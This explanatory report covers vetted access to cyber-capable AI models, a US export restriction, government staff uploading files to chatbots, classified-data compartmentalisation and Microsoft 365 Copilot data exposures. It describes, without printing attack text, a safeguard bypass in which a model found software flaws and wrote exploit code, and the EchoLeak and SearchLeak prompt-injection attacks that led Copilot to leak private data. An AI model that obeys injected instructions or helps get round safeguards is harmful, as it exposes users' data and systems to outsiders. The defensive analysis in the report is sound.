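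These checks are better at establishing who applicants are than what they intend. A two-day review can confirm a passport and a plausible job, but it can't rule out that an employee of a real security firm will use the model on a system the firm has no permission to test. Anthropic therefore keeps most users' conversations for monitoring and can withdraw access at any time.

A vetted firm could also pass its access on to unvetted customers. Anthropic requires separate approval for client work, and it accepts services in which the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only a finished report. It does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model directly. But business customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, Anthropic's product for scanning code and suggesting fixes, without joining the programme. This access is easier to justify because the product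 limits what customers can do with the model.

Biologists have had to wait longer for access. As of September, Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. The programme relaxes the biology safeguards for professional research and leaves the others in place. By November, organisations doing biomedical research could apply, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

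### OpenAI's schemes

OpenAI made a similar division with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It gave the model's strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. With Fable, a weaker model answers such requests instead, which may be enough for routine work. Anthropic's page on Mythos 5.2 lists a cybersecurity score of 61% for GPT-6 Cyber, which may be the restricted version of Astra. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, but each company used its own tasks, so the scores are weak evidence of which model is better.

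Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that OpenAI already had a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity in June, when Anthropic was still preparing to expand its own. Liu, who enrolled in OpenAI's programme and applied to Anthropic's, describes the two as similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

For biology, OpenAI asks for a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organisation and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. The last condition lets OpenAI check the applicant's stated purpose against the organisation's work. A software company, for instance, would have trouble explaining why it needed help with viruses. The affiliation requirement also makes it hard for independent scientists to qualify, whereas Anthropic's cybersecurity programme accepts individuals in its lowest tier.

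### The June 2026 restriction

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter barring foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The ban applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

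According to a Reuters report relayed in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026), the letter warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order came about because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify a number of software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

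Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the two legal grounds the letter cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries.

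Mayer Brown considers both uses new. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests at least some legislators think it lacks that power now. The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

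On 26 June, the government eased the restriction with a second letter, which let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. The letter did not mention Fable. For a few days, therefore, selected US organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while nobody could use Fable, which Anthropic had made safer for the public. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of US organisations while Anthropic negotiated wider access with the government.

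Anthropic argued that the Amazon finding did not justify the order. In its own tests, weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from available tools. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says it supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a fair and transparent process. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the restriction and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

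Nationality is also a poor substitute for vetting. The original order would have let an American criminal use Fable but barred a Canadian who defends hospitals. The second letter came closer to trusted access because it named organisations and covered their staff regardless of citizenship.

### Privacy and unequal access

Vetting requires people to give a private company their identity documents, and sometimes an image of their face. Anthropic also keeps prompts and answers from Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days by default. A security team's records may describe unfixed weaknesses in its employer's systems. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that the government might see the data, and connects the retention period with a White House order on sharing new models before release. That connection is speculative because the order concerned models, not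 customers' conversations.

Anthropic says it needs the records to find attacks spread over many requests. It promises to log every time a person looks at them, to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on them. It has also designed a system that would keep the records in the customer's own cloud storage. Until that system is generally available, some organisations are exempt from retention. Neither arrangement does much for an independent researcher who has no exemption and no cloud storage of that kind.

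Researchers outside the United States have more reason to complain. Glasswing was expanding into more than 15 countries in June, but Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September for US organisations only. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

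Even an honest applicant may be unable to resist compulsion, which is a real risk. But a power company in a country that Anthropic distrusts faces the same attackers as one in Ohio, and has to defend itself with a weaker model. Axios describes AI companies as a new centre of power in cybersecurity because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic can reply that Fable is available worldwide and now finds flaws in source code, which covers much defensive work. Rejected applicants can also reapply after seven days, though that won't help those rejected because of the country they work in.

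### Stolen accounts and open-weight models

A thief who takes over a vetted account gets the same answers as its owner. According to VKTR, an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's most dangerous model days after its launch. Anthropic's main protection is to make stolen credentials less useful. Users with Defense Access must log in with more than a password and replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they can't use these keys at all. The higher tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

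Anthropic's software enforces some of these rules. A workspace that breaks the rules on keys stays inactive, and an organisation that exceeds its user limit in the higher tiers loses access in every workspace until it complies. For other rules, such as background checks, Anthropic relies on the organisation's word. None of the rules would stop an approved employee from misusing the model, so Anthropic would have to notice the misuse in the records.

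People can run an open-weight model on their own computers without an account or identity check. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 was among the models that reproduced the Amazon findings in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic used this to show that Fable had revealed nothing dangerous, but it also shows that vetting can't restrict access to abilities that freely available models already have. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks accounts for this, since its first criterion is how far the attacker gets beyond existing tools.

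Restricting Mythos makes sense only while it can do things that open-weight models can't. Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, was still well behind the leading US models in the government hacking tests, which gives defenders some time to find and fix flaws first. Help Net Security quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, as saying that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs in the Firefox browser. Yet by Mozilla's measures, Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as much as Mythos 5.1 had, so even after Mozilla had checked the browser all year, it still contained flaws that a stronger model could find.

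## Language models on government networks and the files staff give them

Government employees may give language models files that should stay inside the government. In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. CISA helps defend US government networks and critical infrastructure.

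### The CISA uploads

Politico reported the uploads in January 2026, citing unnamed officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees CISA. In the part of the story that ThreatBeat reposted, four officials said none of the files were classified. But some were contracting documents marked "for official use only", a label for sensitive material that the government does not intend to release. The files are not public, so outsiders can't judge how useful they would be to an attacker.

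The uploads set off several automated warnings, according to TechCrunch's *Trump's acting cybersecurity chief uploaded sensitive government docs to ChatGPT*. The warnings are meant to prevent theft or accidental disclosure of files from federal networks, but they apparently did not stop these files from reaching ChatGPT.

Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT. Soon after he arrived in May 2025, he asked the office of CISA's chief information officer for special access to the chatbot, which DHS blocked for other employees at the time. According to The Independent's *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT*, one official told Politico that he had "forced CISA's hand" and then abused the access. CISA's spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, replied that his use was "short-term and limited", with DHS controls in place. She said he last used ChatGPT in mid-July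 under a temporary exception that some other employees also had, and that CISA still blocks it by default.

This reply does not contradict the main allegation. Permission to use ChatGPT does not necessarily cover every file on an employee's computer, and McCarthy did not say in the statement whether the exception allowed these documents. The exception removed the default block, which would have prevented the uploads.

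In August 2025, senior DHS officials reviewed whether the uploads had harmed government systems, but DHS has not published the result. ITPro's *CISA’s interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT* reports that the review found no file was classified, but Politico attributes that claim to the four officials. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February 2026 to ask for the documents, the full review and any guidance he had received on using ChatGPT. Grassley (2026) also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files. He asked for a reply by 19 February, but a search found no published reply.

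### What can happen to an uploaded file

An uploaded file goes to the provider's computers, where software places its text in the model's context. Other users have separate contexts and cannot see it there. But the provider now holds a copy, and the government has to rely on the provider to protect or delete it. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon’s most closely guarded secrets*, warns that the contents may be stored in a temporary cache that the provider can see, or used to train a later model.

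The Independent wrote that data entered into public ChatGPT can be "incorporated into prompts", which could expose it to nearly a billion users. This is wrong about the mechanism, since a prompt is what a user sends to the model, and ChatGPT does not normally add one customer's files to another customer's prompts. TechCrunch described a more plausible route, in which the model trains on the upload and later repeats information from it.

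For a CISA document to reach a stranger that way, OpenAI would have to include the conversation in its training data. The new model would have to learn the details well enough to repeat them, and someone would have to ask a question that led it to do so. Models sometimes repeat passages from their training text, though they are more likely to repeat text that appeared many times than a contract that appeared once. CISA did not say what its controls were, so it's unclear whether they kept Gottumukkala's conversations out of training.

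No evidence has emerged that his files reappeared in the model's answers to other users. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone who received a detail from a CISA contract would probably not recognise it and might think the model had made it up. ITPro quotes Carl Wearn of the security company Mimecast as saying that "control is lost in seconds" once someone enters a document into a public model. That is a fair description of storage, because the government can't take the copy back by itself. Wearn also warned that nobody knows where the data may surface next, but this is only a possibility, and ITPro reported no serious consequences in this case.

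A stored copy is a risk even if no model ever trains on it, because hackers might steal it or a government might demand it. The location of the provider's computers therefore matters. Johnson (2026) reports in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that in October 2026 DHS ordered civilian federal agencies to remove the Chinese model DeepSeek, partly because it sends data to servers in China. Pentagon staff had reportedly used DeepSeek for days after its launch before anyone blocked it. Elsewhere, 49% of office workers in a survey by the security company BlackFog admitted to using AI tools their employer had not approved, according to ITPro.

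### Running the model inside the network

A government can run a language model on a network it controls instead of sending its files to a public chatbot. In May 2024, Microsoft gave US intelligence agencies an air-gapped version of OpenAI's GPT-4, meaning one with no internet connection. A Microsoft executive said it was the first major language model to work in such isolation (Fortune, 2024). Because the model ran in a separate cloud, it kept much of the computing power of a connected system, according to the University of Maryland's *CIA Adopts Microsoft's Generative AI Model for Sensitive Data Analysis*.

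An analyst could give a top-secret report to a language model on an air-gapped network without sending the report to a public service. The air gap also stops a prompt injection from sending data to an outside website.

The protection depends on the model being inside the network. Breaking Defense (2024) quotes a specialist who had often seen products that put a chat window in a secure government cloud but sent every question to a commercial model outside it. The specialist's organisation did not allow such products, but a user could not have told from the chat window where the questions went.

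Anthropic's Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the software and cloud around it. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 to develop AI for national security work. In February 2026, Claude was still the only one of the four companies' chatbots on classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*.

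That soon changed because of a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded a contract for "all lawful purposes" and then declared the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI agreed in March to supply models for classified work. On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reported. Oracle was the eighth, according to OpIndia's *Pentagon signs deals with 8 major tech companies to deploy AI on classified military networks*, which quotes the official statement. The agreements cover two levels of classified computing, Impact Levels 6 and 7.

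The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Claude to other models by September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that a federal appeals court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and that the department has since stopped using the company's products.

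Contracts of this kind can restrict what the military does with a model, but these restrictions do not determine which secrets each employee may see. OpenAI says its agreement rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data the government buys commercially.

### The unclassified platform

Most military staff use a different system, GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025 for unclassified work. By May, more than 1.3 million people had used it. At the end of August, the Pentagon added a military version of ChatGPT after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). It also added a government version of Grok. The platform is open to three million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok*).

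GenAI.mil gives staff an approved place to upload a document like Gottumukkala's, but it does less than commercial products. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to an inbox, link it to other software or build agents with it. The Pentagon said in May that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account unless the Pentagon was counting something much simpler.

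These limits improve security, since a model with no access to an inbox can't leak its contents. But they also give staff a reason to ask for exceptions or use tools at home. If people find a secure system too slow and work around it, it may protect less information than it was designed to.

### Need to know and shared weights

Intelligence agencies divide secrets into compartments so that staff see only what they need to know, and an air gap does not enforce those divisions among the people inside it. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gave German the example of an analyst who covers Iraq and should not read reports from secret agents about Chinese military technology. He said compartmentalization would be lost if every analyst's AI assistant knew all the agency's secrets.

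Retrieval can keep secret information compartmented. German describes an analyst who asks for the number of US warships in the Persian Gulf. Software searches only a library of documents she is cleared to read, and a model on secure servers answers from the results. Neither the library nor the model's weights contain secrets about China, so she can't get any by asking about agents there. Many of these systems erase the questions and answers when the session ends. With permission filtering, the software can also leave a report out of her next search if her supervisor withdraws her access to it.

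Training a model on the same reports would remove that control. Its weights would combine what it learned from every compartment, with no labels on individual facts for software to check. The model could be trained to refuse the Iraq analyst's questions about China, but it would have to recognise every indirect way of asking them. Withdrawing a report would also be harder, because deleting the file would not delete what the model had learned from it.

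Raymond's company, Unstructured, prepares documents for retrieval systems, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. But the argument follows from how weights work, and the Pentagon had reached a similar view by 2024. Breaking Defense reported that year that the department had to protect both its data and the models trained on it, because someone could reverse-engineer the models to reveal the data. A model trained on secrets therefore needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive material in its training data.

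Some military systems combine the two methods. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, published an account of models adapted on classified networks. According to the account, a model can't receive a clearance as a person does, so trust has to come from the network and the choice of training data. Before answering, the model must find and cite documents that contain the answer. This should reduce invented answers and lets the user check the source. Like refusal training, though, this requirement would not reliably prevent the model from revealing secrets in its weights to a user.

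Retrieval software relies on the labels people have given documents, and those labels can be wrong. In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg complained that the Pentagon's outdated procedures led to incorrect classifications. A secret report labeled too low could reach people who should not see it, and one labeled too high would be missing from the searches of people who need it. Even when each document is labeled correctly, the labels may not cover what a model can infer by combining documents, as Morland did with public facts about the hydrogen bomb.

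Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI tools that help classify and declassify documents, with a limited version due within 180 days. The military still has about 140 million paper pages to work through, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. If the pilot succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. An error in it could then affect many more documents at once than one official's mistake usually does.

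### Plans to train on classified data

Early in 2026, MIT Technology Review reported, citing a defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing letting companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises the plan. At the time, models on classified networks could already read secret documents but were not trained on them.

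Training might give a model skills that retrieval does not. A search can find a report about a missile site, but a model needs many examples to learn to recognise such a site in an image. The official said the Pentagon would first test how well models worked after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite pictures. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, described the dilemma to German as a "Catch-22", because a model that learns enough to do its job also "knows too much".

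Under the plan, the companies would train a copy of the model on the classified data in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. These measures address leaks to the companies and to outsiders, but the reported plan includes no way to enforce need to know among the people who use the finished model.

An agency could train a separate model for each combination of compartments, but *n* compartments have 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, or 1,023 for ten compartments. Far fewer would occur in practice, but each would still need its own model, and a change in someone's access could mean building another. With retrieval, one model can serve everyone if the system checks access to each document. Storing each compartment's knowledge in a removable part of the model, as researchers have tried with hazardous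 science, might also help, though that method is imprecise.

The Pentagon could instead let people use a model only if they were cleared for everything in its training data. That would suit a small team working on one subject, but it would rule out a single assistant trained on secrets from across the department.

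## Microsoft 365 Copilot and the files inside an organisation

Ordinary companies also need to keep some employees from reading other employees' files. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, uses permission filtering to do this. It had 15 million paid seats in early 2026, according to *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026). Microsoft says it doesn't train the underlying models on customers' questions, answers or files, so the weights should contain none of a customer's secrets. The secrets an employee can learn from Copilot therefore depend on which documents the software finds and places in the context.

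### From a question to an answer

Microsoft's documentation gives the example of an employee who wants to find an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work. Copilot searches through Microsoft Graph, the service that connects Microsoft's programs to an organisation's mail, chats, calendars and files. It adds the relevant results to the employee's question and sends both to the language model. After the model replies, Copilot queries Graph again to finish the answer, then shows it to the employee. According to Microsoft, Copilot can reach only what the signed-in user has permission to open.

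Copilot uses a semantic index to search by meaning as well as by exact words, so a search for praise can find a message containing the word "amazed". One index covers the files on the organisation's SharePoint sites, where staff keep shared documents, and others cover individual users' mail and documents. New mail is indexed almost immediately, and new files on shared sites are indexed daily. Administrators can exclude a site from the SharePoint index, but they can't switch off semantic indexing.

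Copilot can also search the web. In an example from an older version of Microsoft's privacy documentation, an employee asks for a financial summary of Fabrikam, a company that the employer may buy. Copilot sends Bing the queries "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials". The names of the employee and the employer and the mention of an acquisition stay inside Microsoft 365.

An organisation can restrict what Copilot does with a file that an employee is allowed to open. Staff or software can give a file or email a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential". Some labels only inform the reader, while others also encrypt the file and limit what readers can do with it. Microsoft's compliance documentation distinguishes the right to view a text from the right to copy it, and Copilot generally needs both to summarise encrypted text. The recipient of an email marked "Do Not Forward", for example,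 can read it but not copy from it, so Copilot won't summarise it. Administrators can also set a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with a particular label. Restricted Content Discovery, a SharePoint setting, hides whole sites from Copilot.

| Control | Effect on Copilot | Can the employee still open the file? |
|---|---|---|
| No permission to open the file | Cannot find or use it | No |
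| Label without encryption | Can use it, and shows the label with the answer | Yes |
| Encryption without the right to copy | Can link to it but not summarise it | Yes |
| DLP policy | Can link to it but not summarise it | Yes |
| Restricted Content Discovery | Cannot find the site in a search | Yes |

Microsoft lists many exceptions. A label on a Teams workspace does not carry over to the messages inside it, and Copilot does not recognise labels on meeting chats. A related product, Channel Agent, answers questions in a Teams channel that several people can read. It checks only the permissions of the person who asked, so it could summarise a file that others in the channel aren't allowed to open. Microsoft warns the person asking about this and lets administrators turn the agent off. Data loss prevention (DLP) policies don't stop Channel Agent from summarising labelled files.

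### Files that too many people can open

Permission filtering can't correct a wrong permission. Suppose a manager shares a salary spreadsheet with the whole company because it is quicker than choosing names, then forgets about it. The filter will let Copilot use the spreadsheet to answer anyone in the company. Microsoft calls this oversharing, and its deployment guide describes it as one of the most common risks of introducing Copilot. Microsoft lists several causes, including sharing with a built-in group called "everyone except external users", and says customers of all sizes have overlapping permissions and years of neglected file management.

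Employees could already open these files, and the search built into Microsoft 365 follows the same permissions. But to find a file, they had to know it existed or guess a word in it. With Copilot, someone can ask what managers earn and get an answer from a spreadsheet called "compensation review". Careless permissions did less damage when files were hard to find. Microsoft's index does limit the effect of one common mistake, which is creating a link that works for the whole company. The file is added only to the indexes of employees who open the link, not to the organisation's index.

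An overshared file can be seen by anyone its permissions cover, which may include people in other organisations. Many bodies in England's National Health Service share a single Microsoft 365 environment. NHS guidance warns that if an organisation leaves its data public, staff elsewhere in the service may be able to find it through Copilot. The guidance tells staff to report it if they can access data they should not be able to see.

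Evidence of actual harm is mostly anecdotal. Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, published an account by an NHS worker who opened Copilot and saw personnel folders, meeting notes and files containing sensitive patient information. Afraid of having exposed the files to the internet, the worker panicked, closed Copilot and contacted the data protection team. The account does not show that the files were exposed online, and the worker may have been supposed to see some of them. Microsoft (2025) gives better evidence that oversharing is a practical problem. It told the firms that help customers install its products that accidental access to confidential data often forces IT departments to slow or pause a deployment. Microsoft was promoting its own remedies, but it had little reason to invent delays that cost it Copilot sales.

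Customers have to do most of the work of fixing oversharing. Microsoft's plan starts with an optional pilot and continues after Copilot is in use. Reports identify sites that too many people can open and, according to Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*, sites without an owner. During the review, administrators can limit Copilot to a list of approved sites or hide risky ones. They can also let site owners, who are more likely to know what the files contain, hide sites themselves.

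Hiding a site is a temporary measure because it doesn't change the permissions. An employee with an old link to the salary spreadsheet could still open it. Microsoft told its partners that better control of oversharing sometimes allows a full deployment within two to four weeks. That seems optimistic for an organisation with decades of files, because even with software that counts how many people can open each document, someone has to decide who should have access.

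### Emails labelled confidential

On 21 January 2026, some customers first reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails that their data loss prevention (DLP) policies should have kept from it. In a notice dated 3 February (CW1226324), Microsoft attributed the fault to "a code issue" that let Copilot use labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

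A writer for Office 365 for IT Pros tested the policy after the fix reached his organisation. He sent a confidential email about an invented Project Bunny and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The policy is supposed to work this way. It keeps the text out of the answer but still reveals that a message exists, which matters little when the person asking wrote the message.

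Encryption would probably not have prevented the fault. Under Microsoft's rules, the person who encrypts something always keeps the right to copy from it, so Copilot can summarise people's own encrypted messages for them. The DLP policy was therefore the only control that could have kept Copilot out of most of what is in Sent Items and Drafts.

The fault did not give employees access to each other's mailboxes. Microsoft said its access controls "remained intact", according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*. The NHS, which had posted the notice on a support site, told the BBC that the emails stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information had been exposed, according to a report carried by GMX. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that the affected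 folders presumably held whole threads, including text from other people. The sender would normally have received that text already.

Customers may still have had good reason to object. A law firm might have promised a client that no AI system would process its documents, and a summary would break that promise even if only the lawyer read it. An employee might also pass on a summary more readily than the original email.

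According to TechInformed, public copies of Microsoft's incident notices do not show when the defect began, how many customers it affected or how many emails Copilot processed. Freestone (2026) writes in *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* that the material included legal memos, government correspondence and protected health information. This is plausible, since people do label such emails confidential, but Microsoft has published nothing that confirms it. Customers with the right licence can investigate using Microsoft's audit logs, which record which items Copilot used and what labels they had.

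Microsoft corrected the fault with a worldwide configuration update. The update was reaching customers by 10 February, and the company expected to finish deploying it by the 24th. Office 365 for IT Pros asked for a full report on whether the flaw had always existed or a later change had introduced it. The site also questioned Microsoft's testing. Sent confidential emails normally go into Sent Items, so that folder is an obvious place to check whether the policy works.

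### EchoLeak and similar flaws

Oversharing and the email fault exposed material to people inside an organisation, but EchoLeak could have exposed it to an outsider. Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

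The attack used prompt injection. An outsider sent an email, and when Copilot processed it, private data in Copilot's context could leave the organisation. The recipient did not have to click on anything, and Aim Labs called this the first "zero-click" flaw found in an AI system. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Copilot's default settings were vulnerable, so customers could be exposed without having made a mistake.

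The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the CVE list, a public catalogue of security flaws. The entry describes how an unauthorised attacker could disclose information over a network. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the copy of the entry kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The score is high partly because the attacker needed neither an account nor any action by the victim.

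This was a confused deputy problem, so permission filtering worked as designed but could only limit a theft to what the victim could open, which might be a great deal for a chief executive or an IT administrator. Oversharing would have made it worse, because an attacker could have reached every overshared file by targeting any employee. The failure occurred because the model treated a stranger's text as instructions and the software around it provided a way to send the data out.

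There is no public evidence that anyone used EchoLeak to steal data. The CVE record copied in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists exploitation as "none" on the day of publication, though it also lists the attack as one that could be automated. Microsoft said that no user data had been taken. Outsiders can't check that, but Microsoft runs the service and was best placed to look for signs of an attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw itself, and customers had nothing to install, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*.

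More flaws followed EchoLeak, including one in Copilot for Word in October 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) gives it the same category and score as EchoLeak, 9.3. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists it as repaired and not exploited. The public record is too brief to show how closely it resembled EchoLeak.

Much more is known about SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis disclosed on 15 June 2026. It affected Copilot's enterprise search and combined three bugs, according to The Next Web. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes them as a combination of prompt injection and web security flaws. The victim had to click a link once, but it led to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters that look for suspicious sites would probably have let it through.

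SearchLeak could have exposed emails, calendar entries and indexed files. Any login codes in the emails could have helped an attacker get into the victim's other accounts. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported that Microsoft classed the flaw as critical but scored it only 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The need for a click probably explains part of the difference from EchoLeak's 9.3. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers in early June. ThreatCluster's *Researchers Reveal One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Data* says that Varonis had shown only that the attack was possible, and that nobody had observed a real one.

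In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended version of an attack already seen in about a dozen products. He predicted that the problem would recur in any system that combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. SearchLeak supports this prediction, since it appeared a year after Microsoft repaired EchoLeak and also used prompt injection to get private data out of Copilot.

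### Private code that a search engine had copied

The fourth case involves a different product, Microsoft's web chatbot, which is also called Copilot. According to documentation Microsoft published in 2024, the chatbot drew only on public pages in Bing's index and could not open an organisation's files. In early 2025, it nevertheless returned content that companies had since made private.

The content came from GitHub, a website where programmers keep code in public or private collections called repositories. Lasso, an Israeli security company, noticed that Copilot could return material from one of Lasso's private repositories. Bing had indexed and stored a copy while the repository was public, as TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025) explains. After Lasso made the repository private, strangers could no longer open it on GitHub,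 but Copilot could still use Bing's copy.

Lasso then looked for other repositories in the same position and extracted 20,580 of them through Bing's stored copies. It counted 16,290 affected organisations, including Google, IBM, PayPal and Microsoft. According to the text of its report in the AI Incident Database, the repositories contained more than 300 keys, tokens and other secrets that give access to online services. If each secret was in a different repository, about one repository in 70 contained one, though source code can be valuable even without secrets in it.

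In principle, anyone who used the web version of Copilot could have obtained this material. Lasso's collection shows that the material was available, but not that criminals took it. Anyone could also have copied the repositories directly while they were public. In the press release announcing its findings, Lasso (2025) called the repositories private, which they were by then, so a reader could easily miss that they had all been public first. Lasso also sells protection against such risks.

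Lasso told Microsoft that the stored copies were a security risk. Microsoft replied that the caching behaviour was "acceptable", according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot*. Microsoft has a case, since search engines have long kept copies of public pages and the owners had put these pages online. But an owner who corrects a mistake within an hour would not expect a chatbot to repeat the contents months later. Copilot could still return the material when TechCrunch published its report, so making a repository private was not enough. Owners could cancel a leaked key, but they had no similar way to make leaked code useless.

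An organisation's index in Microsoft 365 should be less prone to this. The index is part of the same system as the permissions, and the software limits each search to what the current user may open. If a file's owner makes it private, it should therefore disappear from colleagues' results even if the index still contains its text. Bing treats everything it indexes as public, so it had no permissions to check.

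### How Microsoft and its critics divide the responsibility

Microsoft holds customers responsible for permissions. Its older privacy documentation tells them to use the permission tools in services such as SharePoint so that the right people can access the right content. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* reports that an update of 18 August 2026 kept the rule that Copilot shows only what a user can already access. Petri agrees with Microsoft that permissions are the customer's responsibility, and the NHS guidance says Copilot may draw attention to problems that already existed.

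This account of how oversharing happens is fair, but it leaves out Microsoft's part. Microsoft designed the sharing options that customers now have to correct, including the group that contains almost everyone. It also switched on semantic indexing for every Copilot customer. People who chose broad permissions ten years ago could not have known that software would later search their files by meaning. Some remedies also depend on what a customer pays. The reports on overshared sites come with a Copilot licence, but Microsoft's indexing guide places its data loss prevention product in the more expensive E5 package and suggests that customers without it exclude whole sites from the index.

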